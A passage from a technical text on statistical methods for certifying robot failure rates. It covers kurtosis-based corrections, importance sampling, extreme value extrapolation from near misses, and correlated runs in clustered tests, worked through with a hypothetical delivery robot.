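A tester can allow for the error of the normal approximation if that error has a known limit. This is mainly useful for graded scores without a known range, such as the damage per trip. For such scores, the usual assumption is a limit K on the kurtosis.

Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2025), in *Can we have it all?*, first treat the case of a known variance. An ordinary two-sided interval with error probability δ uses the point on the normal curve with probability 1 − δ/2 below it. They use the point with probability 1 − δ/2 + r below it instead, where r is a limit on the Berry-Esseen error. A limit on the kurtosis also limits the third moment, which gives

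r = 0.469 K^(3/4)/√n

If r is δ/2 or more, no such point exists, and the interval has to include every number. Suppose the maker can justify K = 10 and wants 95% confidence. With known variance, the multiplier changes as follows:

| Trips | Multiplier | Extra width compared with the usual 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | none (the interval is infinite) | – |
| 20,000 | 2.49 | 27% |
| 100,000 | 2.13 | 9% |
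| 1 million | 2.01 | 2% |

The allowance disappears as the sample grows, so the interval ends up as narrow as the ordinary one. Derumigny and colleagues also use a more detailed expansion of the error to derive a tighter bound, whose main term is about half as large when K is 10.

In practice the tester has to estimate the variance and may underestimate it, but the limit on the kurtosis helps here too. The probability that the estimate, measured around the true mean, is below 1/a of the true variance is at most

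e^(−n(1 − 1/a)²/(2K))

With K = 10, 100,000 trips and a = 1.05, this probability is about 1 in 84,000. The corrected interval includes it in its allowance and is slightly wider, to cover an estimate that is too low by the factor a.

In the older method of Hickernell and colleagues, the tester calculates the sample size instead of the width. The tester first estimates the variance from an initial sample and multiplies it by a safety factor, then uses the enlarged variance and a Berry-Esseen inequality to calculate how many new observations will achieve the desired margin. The size of the first sample determines how large a kurtosis the method can tolerate. For example, a first sample of 10,000 trips, a safety factor of 1.5 and a 2.5% chance of error in the first stage allow a kurtosis of about 29.

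Hickernell and colleagues argue that assuming a limit on the kurtosis is more reasonable than assuming one on the variance. If the maker records damage in cents instead of euros, the variance becomes 10,000 times larger but the kurtosis doesn't change. Setting the kurtosis limit too high also adds few runs in many cases, while the number of runs grows in proportion to any overestimate of the variance.

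Both corrections are a poor choice for failure counts. If a robot has a failure rate p of 0.04%, the kurtosis of its trip outcomes is about 1/p, or 2,500. With the safety factor of 1.5, the first stage of the two-stage method would then need about 880,000 trips, and the simple formula for r would need 44 million before the interval became finite. Clopper-Pearson gives a valid bound after any number of trips and doesn't require a limit on the kurtosis.

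Derumigny and colleagues also prove that no correction can remove all the excess width from intervals for failure rates. No method gives an interval for p that has at least its stated coverage at every sample size and whose coverage also approaches the stated level uniformly, meaning at the same pace for every p between 0 and 1. If a robot is so safe that p is far below 1/n, almost every test has no failures and gives the same interval. Coverage is then close to 100% if that interval contains p and close to zero if it doesn't. A method that guarantees its stated coverage can't have coverage near zero, so its coverage must be close to 100%. The conservatism that critics see in Clopper-Pearson for rare failures is therefore partly a property of every guaranteed method that uses only the data.

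### When the normal approximation is acceptable

Bowyer and colleagues concede that the central limit theorem is usually sufficient when its assumptions hold, but add that it is hard to know in advance whether a sample is large enough. For i.i.d. failure records, the tester can largely check this afterwards by counting the failures and the safe runs. In 10,000 scenarios, the Wald bound's actual error probability is about 5.7% with 100 expected failures and 5.3% with 400, instead of 5%. About 100 failures, with at least as many safe runs, is therefore a sensible minimum for a 95% bound. The tester doesn't know the expected number of failures, but a robot with 50 expected failures would reach 100 in fewer than one in a billion tests.

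That minimum applies only to moderate confidence levels. With the same 100 expected failures, a Wald bound at 99.9% confidence is wrong in about 0.27% of campaigns, nearly three times the stated 0.1%. The normal curve is symmetric but the distribution of the count is not, and this difference matters more further into the tail. A maker who raises the confidence level to cover many software updates, or many tests at once, should not use the normal formula to calculate the stricter bounds.

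The result should also be far from the threshold. Suppose the city's limit for a minor failure, such as a late delivery, is 5%, and the robot has 400 in 10,000 trips. The Wald bound is 4.32% and the exact bound is 4.34%. Both are well below 5%, so the error in the approximation can't change the decision. With the 0.1% limit for serious failures, the two methods differ by one in the number of failures they allow. If the decision depends on which formula the tester uses, the approximation is unsuitable.

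Even a poor approximation can be acceptable if a missed bound does little harm. Planning is the clearest example. Suppose the maker believes that the true rate p is 0.04% and wants an 80% chance of showing that it is below the limit θ of 0.1%. The normal approximation suggests

n ≈ [(1.645√(θ(1 − θ)) + 0.842√(p(1 − p)))/(θ − p)]²

or about 13,200 trips, where 0.842 is the multiplier for 80%. The exact calculation shows that a test of this length allows seven failures and that the robot passes 84% of the time. If the approximation had been worse, the maker would have wasted some computing time or failed a test that a longer one might have passed. It wouldn't have made an unsafe robot more likely to pass, because the final decision still depends on the exact bound.

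Comparing two versions of the software during development is similar. If the old version fails in 400 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one in 340 of another 10,000, the normal 95% interval for the improvement runs from 0.08 to 1.12 percentage points. Running both versions on the same scenarios can narrow this interval. If both fail in 300 scenarios, only the old one in another 100, and only the new one in another 40, the observed improvement is again 0.6 points, but the interval is 0.37 to 0.83. Pairing helps because difficult scenarios affect both versions, so they cancel out when the results are subtracted. If the interval is wrong, the developers may keep the inferior version, but that version still has to pass an exact test on fresh scenarios.

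The same minimum requirements for the number of failures apply when comparing two models. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the normal interval for the difference between two models contained the true difference far less often than its stated level when tests were small. Inverting Fisher's exact test gives an interval for the ratio of the two models' odds of success. This interval is guaranteed to have at least its stated coverage, but it tends to be too wide. For small comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian analysis, which also directly gives the probability that one model is better, if the tester accepts the prior.

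A strong objection to using the normal approximation at all for a single failure rate is that the Clopper-Pearson bound can be calculated from the same two numbers, k and n, without running the robot again. Even a tester who plans for a fixed margin needs few extra runs to get the guarantee. For a margin of 1 percentage point at 95% confidence, the normal formula requires up to 9,604 runs, and Clopper-Pearson requires 9,701, about 1% more. The final bound in a safety case based on i.i.d. failures should therefore be exact.

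### Graded scores and ratios

The approximation is more useful when each run produces a graded score, because the guaranteed bounds can then be looser. In the earlier example with 100 insured payouts of €1,000, the normal bound on the average payout is €11.64 per trip, compared with €13.50 for Gaffke's guaranteed bound. Most of the difference is an allowance for larger payouts that the test missed. The lower normal bound is justified only if the maker has good reason to believe that no such payouts occur, and in that case a cap below €10,000 would lower the guaranteed bound too.

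The normal approximation can also be more accurate for graded scores than for counts. Hickernell and colleagues cite Peter Hall's result that, when scores are not confined to evenly spaced values, the coverage error of a two-sided normal interval shrinks in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n. The size of that error depends on the skewness and kurtosis of the scores. The main effect of skewness has opposite signs in the two tails, so it cancels in a two-sided interval but not in a one-sided bound. A two-sided interval with good coverage can therefore still miss too often on the dangerous side.

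Budde and colleagues measured the coverage of normal intervals for graded quantities in 44 cases from a standard collection of verification models. In each case they computed a 95% interval from 1,000 runs and repeated this 5,000 times. The average coverage was 94.6% and the lowest was 90.8%. In ten cases coverage fell too far below 95% to be due to chance. Student's t-distribution, a common correction for small samples, gave nearly the same results. The two guaranteed methods covered the true value in at least 99.9% of repetitions, so their intervals were much wider than necessary. When the researchers instead stopped each test as soon as the normal interval was narrow enough, the lowest coverage was 72.3%.

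Those models had none of the rare, extreme outcomes that matter most for safety. In a separate example, Budde and colleagues made the average depend on a high reward with a probability of 1 in 1,000. With 500 runs, the 95% normal interval contained the true average about 39% of the time, because most samples never included the reward. The normal interval may well fail in the same way for the delivery robot's average damage per trip.

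Many safety measures are not averages at all. The robot's failures per kilometre, for instance, are a ratio of two totals that both vary from test to test, so the binomial calculation no longer applies. The usual solution is the delta method, which replaces a smooth function of averages with its straight-line approximation near the observed values and then applies the central limit theorem. For a ratio R of failures to distance, with d the distance of a trip and f its outcome, the standard error is approximately

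(standard deviation of f − Rd) / (average distance × √n)

Suppose the robot fails 400 times in 10,000 trips that average 2 kilometres, with a standard deviation of 1 kilometre, and that failures are unrelated to distance. The estimate is 20 failures per 1,000 kilometres, with a standard error of about 1, and the approximate 95% upper bound is 21.6. With 400 failures, this bound is probably accurate enough for most purposes. After a test with no failures, the approximate bound would again be zero.

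The same applies to the F1 score, which combines the share of a detector's alarms that are real with the share of real cases it detects. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for this score were too narrow in small samples, while a Bayesian interval based on the four underlying counts contained the true value about as often as it should. A maker who needs a guarantee can often choose a simpler measure. If the city accepts a limit per trip rather than per kilometre, for trips of the kind tested, each outcome is 0 or 1 again and the maker can use the exact bound.

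## Rare failures, reweighted samples and extrapolated tails

Under the exact bound, showing that a robot fails at most once in a billion trips takes about 3 billion failure-free runs. Testers have two main ways to shorten such a test. One is importance sampling, suggested by He and colleagues, which oversamples dangerous scenarios. The other is extreme value theory, which uses the more common near misses to estimate how often crashes happen.

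### Drawing dangerous scenarios more often

Let P(x) be the nominal probability of scenario x, meaning its probability under the distribution whose failure rate the maker wants to know. Let Q(x) be the probability with which the maker actually samples it. The maker draws n scenarios from Q, gives each outcome the weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), and averages the weighted outcomes:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ)

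A scenario that the maker samples ten times too often therefore counts for a tenth as much. The estimate is unbiased because Q cancels from its expected value:

E[w(x) f(x)] = Σ Q(x) × (P(x)/Q(x)) × f(x) = Σ P(x) f(x) = p

This requires Q to give a nonzero probability to every failure that can occur under P. *Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification* (2026), a paper on financial risk, adds that the tester must calculate the weights exactly and that the average squared weight of the failures must be finite.

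Suppose icy crossings make up 1% of the delivery robot's trips, and the robot fails on 4% of them and on no other trips. Its failure rate is then 0.04%. The maker devotes half of its 10,000 runs to icy crossings, so each of these runs has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The test produces 200 failures on average, which gives an estimate of 200 × 0.02/10,000 = 0.04%. The estimate's standard error is 0.0028 percentage points, compared with 0.020 for plain sampling. The maker would need about 510,000 plain runs to get the same standard error.

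The variance of the estimate is

(p × w̄ − p²)/n

where w̄ is the average weight of the failures that occur under P. In plain sampling every weight is 1, so importance sampling lowers the variance exactly when w̄ is below 1. The ideal sampler would draw only failures, in proportion to their nominal probabilities. Every weight would then equal p, and a single run would reveal the failure rate. But nobody can build this sampler without already knowing p, as Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*.

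Even an imperfect sampler can greatly reduce the number of draws needed. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, uses the example of values more than five standard deviations above the mean of a normal distribution. Ten million plain draws contain about three such values, while a sampler that starts at five standard deviations produces one on every draw.

### Missing half of the failures

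Now suppose the robot has two weaknesses. Icy crossings and trips into low sun each make up 1% of its trips, and it fails on 2% of each, so the failure rate is still 0.04%. The maker knows only about the ice and devotes 99.9% of the runs to it.

A test of 10,000 runs then includes about 10 trips without ice, each with a weight of 990. In 99.8% of such tests, none of these trips ends in a low-sun failure. The maker sees about 200 failures on ice and estimates a failure rate of 0.02%, with a standard error of 0.0014 percentage points. The true rate is twice as high, 14 standard errors above the estimate. In the other 0.2% of tests, a low-sun failure occurs, and its weight raises the estimate to about 10%. These rare overestimates offset the usual underestimates, so the method is unbiased. Its actual standard error is 0.44 percentage points, about 300 times the reported one and 22 times that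 of plain sampling.

The normal approximation fails here even though the test contains 200 failures, twice as many as would be enough in plain sampling. A high failure count doesn't help when the failures missing from the sample would have had very different weights. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021), a review, notes that the variance of a weighted estimate is usually harder to approximate than the quantity being estimated.

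This kind of underestimation occurs, for example, when failures are values of a standard normal variable above 5 or below −5, and the sampler is centred on +5. The true failure probability is 5.7 in 10 million, but the estimate settles near 2.9 in 10 million because the sampler almost never draws a value below −5. Such a draw would have a weight of at least 10¹⁶, but its probability is below 10⁻²³. Arief and colleagues prove that, despite the underestimate, the relative error calculated from the sample will very probably look acceptable unless the number of runs grows exponentially as the failures move further out.

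*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes the same thing happening in an experiment that tested several methods on a two-dimensional problem with two separate groups of failures. One method, which adapts a single bell-shaped sampler to the failures it finds, located only one group. It underestimated the failure probability by about 50%, although its reported relative error was below 5% in most settings.

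The danger grows when a scenario has many steps, because the weight of a run is the product of its weights at every step. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, simulated an automatic braking system that crashes only if its obstacle detector fails many times in a row. None of 10,000 plain runs crashed. A simple hand-designed sampler caused crashes in 77 of 100 runs and estimated the crash probability at 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸, with a standard error about a fifth as large. A sampler that learned from earlier runs caused crashes in only 52 of 100 runs, but its estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, about 10³³ times higher, because many of the crashes produced by the hand-designed sampler were of an extremely improbable kind.

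Testers often stop an importance-sampled test once the normal margin is a small enough fraction of the estimate. A test can satisfy this rule too early if it has not yet sampled a heavily weighted failure. Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024), in *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*, repeated a published test of a simulated self-driving car 100 times. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2025), in *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query*, report that the estimates diverged considerably even though each test stopped only at a 3% margin. Capito, Castillo and Weng consider a small margin a necessary but not sufficient sign of accuracy. They also compared two controllers for a simulated walking robot, testing each 35 times. In 35 of the 1,225 possible pairings of one test from each controller, the controller that otherwise looked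 riskier appeared safer.

### What the effective sample size detects

The usual check on the weights is the effective sample size:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals the number of runs, n, when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when one weight dominates, so the formula detects this kind of imbalance well. If 9,999 runs have a weight of 1 and the last has a weight of 10,000, the effective sample size is about 4.

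Effective sample size is much less useful for finding missed failures. In the low-sun example, the 10 trips without ice have such large weights that the effective sample size is only about 10. It would be just as low if the robot never failed in low sun and the estimate were excellent. If the maker dropped those 10 trips and tested only icy crossings, all weights would be equal and the effective sample size would rise to the full 10,000, even though the test would have no chance of finding a low-sun failure.

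*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) gives an example in which the target distribution has eight clusters and the sampler reproduces only one. The effective sample size was about 99% of the actual sample size, although the sampler missed 87% of the target's probability. Xu proves that the two sizes can be equal however much the sampler misses, as long as it has the right proportions within the region it reaches. The effective sample size does fall if the sampler reaches every region but in the wrong proportions.

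Using several samplers does not solve the problem if they all gather in one place. In *Beyond Effective Sample Size*, Mousavi and Elvira (2026) placed five samplers on a target with five clusters. With one sampler on each cluster, the effective sample size was 79% of the actual sample size. With all five on the same cluster, it was still 73%. Their alternative measure fell from 5 to 1, reflecting the fact that four of the samplers were redundant. But it compares samplers only with each other, so it cannot detect a cluster that none of them has reached. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) acknowledges that a diagnostic based on the largest weights has the same limitation. A separate search for missing regions may find some, but Xu proves that no finite number of evaluations can certify that none remain.

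### Keeping a share of ordinary scenarios

The most direct repair is a defensive mixture. The maker draws a share α of the scenarios from a sampler S that concentrates on suspected failures, and the remaining 1 − α from the nominal distribution. The sampling probability is then

Q(x) = α S(x) + (1 − α) P(x)

Since Q(x) is at least (1 − α)P(x), no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). If half the scenarios are nominal, the largest possible weight is 2. This cap holds for a whole run only if the maker chooses between S and P once for that run. If the maker mixes them separately at each step, the cap applies only to each step's weight, and over 100 steps weights of up to 2 can multiply to about 10³⁰.

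Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use this cap to obtain a bound with guaranteed coverage. Clopper-Pearson does not apply, because a weighted failure no longer counts as exactly 1. But every weighted outcome lies between 0 and 1/(1 − α), so dividing by the cap gives a score between 0 and 1. They apply the empirical Bernstein bound to these scores and multiply the result by the cap:

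U = average + √(2s² ln(2/δ)/n) + (1/(1 − α)) × 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

Here s² is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. With n = 10,000, α = 0.5 and 95% confidence, about 37% of the robot's tests would still miss the low-sun failures. After a test that misses them, the bound would be about 0.20%, above the true value of 0.04%.

However, it would also exceed the city's limit of 0.1%, whereas plain sampling gives an exact bound of 0.092% after four failures. The last term alone contributes 0.17 percentage points. Gaffke's bound would reduce this to about 0.06, but no guaranteed bound can do much better, because failures outside the region that S covers can appear only in the nominal half of the test, and 5,000 clean runs cannot rule out a failure rate of just under 0.06%. For the same reason, certifying a rate of one in a billion still takes about 3 billion nominal runs, unless a proof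 excludes failures outside the suspected region. The defensive mixture speeds up only the measurement of failures that the maker already knows how to find.

Dietrich and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems. In each, they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model, to predict where failures occur, then sampled more often from a region around the predicted failures.

The first system was a car with adaptive cruise control following another car. The researchers calculated a set of supposedly safe starting conditions on the assumption that the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, then simulated it braking at only 3. A run failed if the cars collided within 10 seconds. From 100 million plain runs, they estimated the true failure rate at 0.845%. With ten times as many runs, the importance-sampling bound came about ten times closer to this rate, while the exact bound from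 plain sampling came about three times closer. The importance-sampling bound converges this quickly only while the last term of the formula, which shrinks with 1/n, is the largest part of the margin. In larger samples the square-root term becomes the largest and convergence slows.

The second system was a four-rotor drone with 12 state variables. It had to be above 0.92 metres after the first second and stay below 1.5 metres for five seconds. With a million runs, α = 0.15 and a one-in-a-million chance of error, importance sampling gave an upper bound of 1.38% on the failure rate, and plain sampling gave 1.43%. The true rate was about 1.37%. The importance sampling bound is slightly lower than expected, since the formula gives about 1.39% on average even if the sampler matches the failures perfectly, and Dietrich and colleagues say that their sampler missed some.

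Neither system had truly rare failures. A million plain runs of the drone contain about 13,700 failures, more than enough for a precise exact bound. The experiments show that importance sampling can tighten a bound on a failure rate near 1%, but they don't test it on the much lower rates for which engineers most need it. The guarantee also requires, among other conditions, an adequate simulator and an appropriate nominal distribution, according to *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from DNV, the assurance company where one of the researchers works. An error in the nominal distribution makes the weights wrong.

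### Certificates that rely on the shape of the failure region

Arief and colleagues try to avoid missing failures by estimating an upper bound on the failure rate. They first find a set of scenarios that is certain to contain every failure, then use importance sampling to estimate the probability of that set. The set may also contain some safe scenarios, because an overestimate of the failure rate is acceptable for a safety claim.

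To find such a set, they assume that if a scenario ends in failure, every scenario that is at least as extreme in all respects does too. So if the robot crosses safely with a given amount of ice and a given cyclist speed, it would also cross safely with less ice and a slower cyclist. Each safe run therefore rules out the scenarios that are milder in every respect, and the remaining set contains all the failures. A neural network smooths the ragged boundary of this set without excluding any of it. The method then finds the most probable point in each part of the set and centres a sampler there, so that no part goes unsampled.

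Their certificate guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the estimate is no more than a chosen fraction below the true failure rate p. As failures become rarer, the number of runs needed grows only with a power of log(1/p), rather than with 1/p. This growth rate doesn't give the number of runs that a particular test needs, so the result is weaker in practice than the bound from a defensive mixture. It also requires the scenario variables to follow a normal distribution or another one with similarly thin tails.

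Arief and colleagues simulated a self-driving car behind a human driver who changed acceleration at random every four seconds for a minute. Plain sampling produced no crashes in 10,000 runs, while their method gave upper and lower bounds that were consistent with each other. They say this scenario only comes close to satisfying the assumption about extremes, so the certificate doesn't strictly cover it.

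The assumption is often doubtful for robots that react to danger. A delivery robot might slow down on thick ice but slip on a thin layer it fails to notice. Capito and colleagues observe that a harder push does not necessarily make a walking robot more likely to fall. In a 2025 talk, *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*, Arief acknowledged that it may not be easy to guarantee that a set contains all failures, and that the bound becomes loose when there are many variables.

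In an earlier paper, *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020), Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues moved a population of scenarios towards failure in stages, rather than choosing a single sampler, and multiplied the estimated ratios between stages. A probability of one in a million can then be estimated as a product of six factors of one in ten. On six test problems, with failure rates between about 2 in 10,000 and 4 in a million, their method had the smallest error of the four they compared. For one simulated rocket landing, the typical error was 10% of the true rate, compared with 105% for plain sampling with the same number of simulations. Their theoretical results apply in the limit of many samples and long runs of the algorithm, so they don't provide a guaranteed bound for a finite test.

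### Extrapolating from near misses

Failure records don't distinguish a trip with five metres to spare from one with five centimetres. Extreme value theory uses this difference. Traffic researchers often measure closeness to a crash by the time to collision, which is how long two road users would take to collide if neither changed speed or direction, and which is zero in a crash.

*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) uses a common version of the method. The analyst keeps only the near misses, meaning encounters with a time to collision below some threshold, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to how far each one falls below it. For a near miss, the probability of falling more than y seconds below the threshold is then

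(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). Setting y equal to the threshold gives the share of near misses that would be crashes, and multiplying it by the frequency of near misses gives the crash rate.

Suppose 200 of the robot's 10,000 trips have a time to collision below 2 seconds, none ends in a crash, and the fitted scale is 0.2 seconds. The estimated crash rate depends heavily on the shape:

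| Shape ξ | Estimated crash rate |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 |
| −0.05 | 1 in 52 million |
| 0 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 0.05 | 1 in 166,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 51,000 |

With 200 near misses, the standard error of the estimated shape is about 0.07, which is too large to distinguish reliably between neighbouring rows. Refitting the scale for each shape would reduce the differences between rows somewhat. At ξ = −0.1, the fitted tail ends at exactly zero seconds, so the model gives a crash zero probability.

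The mathematical basis is a limit theorem, similar to the central limit theorem. For a wide class of distributions, the tail beyond a threshold approaches the Pareto form as the threshold becomes more extreme. The theorem doesn't determine how close the tail is to that form at a threshold of 2 seconds. The standard analysis also assumes that the near misses are independent and come from one distribution.

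The most questionable assumption is that crashes are more extreme versions of the observed near misses. If the robot sometimes brakes late, its close calls may indicate how often it brakes too late to avoid a crash. But if it occasionally fails to detect a cyclist at all, it won't brake, and its record of late braking doesn't show how often this happens.

Researchers can compare the extrapolation with crash records for ordinary traffic, but not for a new delivery robot, which has no crash history. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* reports that earlier studies found extreme value methods predicted crash frequency more accurately than regression did. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review, describes a study that used self-driving cars' sensor data to estimate crash risk on six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and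 Los Angeles.

Without further assumptions, 10,000 trips without a crash support a 95% upper bound of 0.03% on the crash rate, or about 1 in 3,300. Every estimate in the table is far lower because it assumes a particular shape for the tail. Two robots could have the same distribution of near misses down to 0.3 seconds but very different crash rates, and a test with no encounters closer than that could not reveal the difference.

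## Why the runs of one machine may not be independent

The bounds so far assume that the maker draws a fresh scenario for every run. A simulator can do this quickly, but in physical tests, moving a robot to a new place usually takes much longer than running it again in the same one. Suppose the delivery robot's maker builds mock pavements in 100 randomly chosen rooms and runs the robot 100 times in each. The test again has 10,000 runs, but a glossy floor in one room may affect all 100 runs there. A failure in a room is therefore evidence that other runs in that room will fail, even for someone who already knows the overall failure rate p. This means the outcomes are no longer independent, although they are still identically distributed.

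### Where the correlation comes from

Besides a shared place, *Physical AI* lists shared operators and continuous operation as sources of dependence between runs. The machine itself is another source, because if its camera sits slightly off-centre, it does so in every run. Ten thousand runs with one robot are a large sample of trips, but they include only one robot, and the customers will receive different ones.

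Consecutive segments of one drive often present the same difficulties. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) point out that a sudden change in driving conditions can lead a self-driving car to make several mistakes in a row. A first failure can also corrupt the software's internal state, which makes the next failure more likely. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) give an invented log of a monitor that decides whether to override a car's planned movement. The log contains six consecutive decisions about nearly the same situation, as the distance to a tracked object falls from 24.6 to 20.9 metres.

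Resetting the scene between runs removes some of the correlation, but dirt on the wheels and dents in the parcels carry over from one run to the next. In *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026) reset the software and the task between attempts, and describe this as an approximation to independence.

Simulated runs can be correlated too, because they reuse the same digital objects. *HolidayFactory 1.0* generated 72 objects automatically, and 39 of them needed at least one collision shape rebuilt after the first conversion to the simulator's format. In one type of fault, the thin wall of a container vanishes. The software checks for such faults, but any fault it missed would affect every run that used the object.

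Using several robots doesn't make their runs independent if the robots all work in the same storm. Salako and Muhammad note that data from self-driving cars can cluster by route and weather.

### Correlation within a run and between runs

The robot's position at one moment largely determines its position at the next, so correlation within a single run is unavoidable. It is harmless because the whole run has one outcome, f(x). *Physical AI* therefore counts an episode of 1,000 time steps as one trial. Correlation becomes a problem when a tester counts the parts of a run as separate outcomes, or when separate runs influence each other or share a cause.

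*VABAR* (2026), a benchmark for robot agents, defines a trial according to how each task works. When a robot sorts independently sampled objects, each object is a trial. But when it fits several gears together, each inserted gear changes the geometry for the next, so the complete task is one trial. The benchmark then uses success with each gear only to diagnose problems.

The right unit also depends on the claim. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, states that a claim about unseen objects depends on the number of objects tested, not on the number of runs. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* follows this rule in one experiment by averaging the runs from five starting positions into a single score per object. Similarly, differences between the 100 test rooms are a source of sampling error because the city wants to know how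 the delivery robot will do in other places. If the robot were only going to work in those 100 rooms, the differences between them would not be a source of sampling error.

Tests of medical robots can have very few independent units. *EndoRSI* (2026), a study of a robot that steers an endoscope, used six pig windpipes in two groups of three, with seven repetitions in each windpipe for each condition. A condition tested on one group therefore has 21 trials. If all 21 succeeded and were independent, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 13%. If the outcome depended only on the windpipe, the sample size would be 3 and the bound would be 63%.

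### How much the variance grows

The earlier derivation of the standard error used independence to eliminate the cross terms, one for each pair of different runs. Now let ρ be the correlation between two runs in the same room. The cross term for such a pair is ρp(1 − p), while pairs from different rooms still contribute nothing. Each of the n runs shares its room with m − 1 others, so

Var(k) = np(1 − p) + n(m − 1)ρp(1 − p) = np(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

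The factor in square brackets is the variance inflation, or design effect. The effective sample size is the number of runs divided by this factor. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of software editing, uses this measure in the same way for repeated attempts at one task. The effective sample size for weighted scenarios has a different formula, despite the shared name.

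For 100 rooms with 100 runs each and ρ = 0.05, the inflation is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. The 10,000 runs are worth about 1,700 independent ones, and the standard error is 2.4 times as large as the usual formula indicates. With the same correlation and the same total number of runs, the result depends heavily on the number of rooms:

| Rooms | Runs per room | Variance inflation | Effective sample size |
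|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 50.95 | 196 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.95 | 1,681 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.45 | 6,897 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |

More runs in the same 100 rooms would add little. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches but never exceeds the number of rooms divided by ρ, which is 2,000 here. Gläßer and colleagues derive the same limit by splitting the variance into a part between scenes and a part within them, and repeating runs reduces only the part within scenes.

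Even a correlation of 0.05 can reflect substantial differences between rooms, depending on the failure rate p. If p is 4%, the failure rates of individual rooms have a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points. If failures are rare, nearly all rooms may be harmless and a few not. Suppose the robot fails only in certain bad rooms, with the same probability in every run there. Then ρ is approximately that probability. With ρ = 0.05 and p = 0.04%, the robot fails in about 5% of runs in a bad room, and 0.8% of rooms are bad. A test in 100 rooms then has a 45% chance of producing no failures, compared with 1.8% if the runs were independent.

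### Exact bounds fail too

The Clopper-Pearson bound is exact for the binomial distribution, which correlated outcomes do not follow. The city's test, which admits a robot with at most four failures in 10,000 runs, therefore loses its guarantee. If a robot's true failure rate is exactly 0.1%, the limit, and its failures occur in bad rooms as described, it passes about 26% of the time, compared with 2.9% if the runs were independent.

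In the extreme case the room decides the outcome completely, so that ρ = 1 and all 100 runs in a room end the same way. One run per room would then have been just as informative. If the test has no failures, the exact bound for 100 independent rooms is

1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 2.95%

Treating the 10,000 runs as independent gives a 95% upper bound of 0.030% on the robot's failure rate, about a hundred times lower than the bound from counting each of the 100 rooms as one observation. If the robot always fails in one room in 1,000 and never fails elsewhere, its failure rate is exactly the city's limit, but 90% of tests include no such room, so it passes them. If it always fails in one room in 100, its failure rate is ten times the limit, and it still passes 37% of tests.

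Methods that let the tester stop at any time do not correct for dependence between runs. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which uses such a method to compare robot policies, says it relies "crucially on i.i.d. evaluation data".

The maker can restore the guarantee by counting rooms instead of runs and treating a room as failed if any run in it fails. A room is at least as likely to fail as a single run, so a Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the room failure rate is also a valid upper bound on p. This holds however the runs within a room depend on each other, as long as the rooms are independent random draws.

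When many rooms contain a failure, the maker can get a tighter bound by recording the share of runs that failed in each room. These shares are independent scores between 0 and 1, so Gaffke's bound applies to them. If each of the 100 rooms had exactly 4 failures, the bound would be 6.8%, compared with 4.34% from Clopper-Pearson for 10,000 independent runs. Gaffke's bound is higher because it allows for rooms much worse than any in the test.

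### Clustered standard errors

A tester who prefers the normal approximation can estimate the extra variance from the data. Clustered standard errors do this without a separate value for ρ. Let k_g be the number of failures in room g. With m runs in every room, the expected number at the observed overall share is mk/n, and the clustered standard error is

√(Σ (k_g − mk/n)²) / n

The sum has one squared difference for each room. A room's squared difference is large when failures pile up in that room and small when its failures and safe runs balance out.

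Suppose the robot fails 400 times in 10,000 trials, with 20 failures in each of 20 rooms and none in the other 80. The average is 4 failures per room, so the squared differences from the average add up to 20 × 16² + 80 × 4² = 6,400. The standard error is the square root of that sum divided by the number of trials, 80/10,000, or 0.80 percentage points, compared with 0.20 from the ordinary formula. Using the larger standard error raises the 95% upper bound from 4.3% to 5.3%. *Physical AI* recommends a related method, the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole tasks, runs or sites instead of individual trials.

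Both methods use only the rooms in the test to estimate how much rooms differ. If the test has few rooms, the estimated variance may be far too low. If no run failed, every k_g is zero, so the clustered standard error is also zero.

### Random-effects models

In a random-effects model, each room has its own failure rate, drawn from a distribution whose average is p, and the runs in a room are independent once its rate is fixed. The analyst estimates the average and the spread of the rates together.

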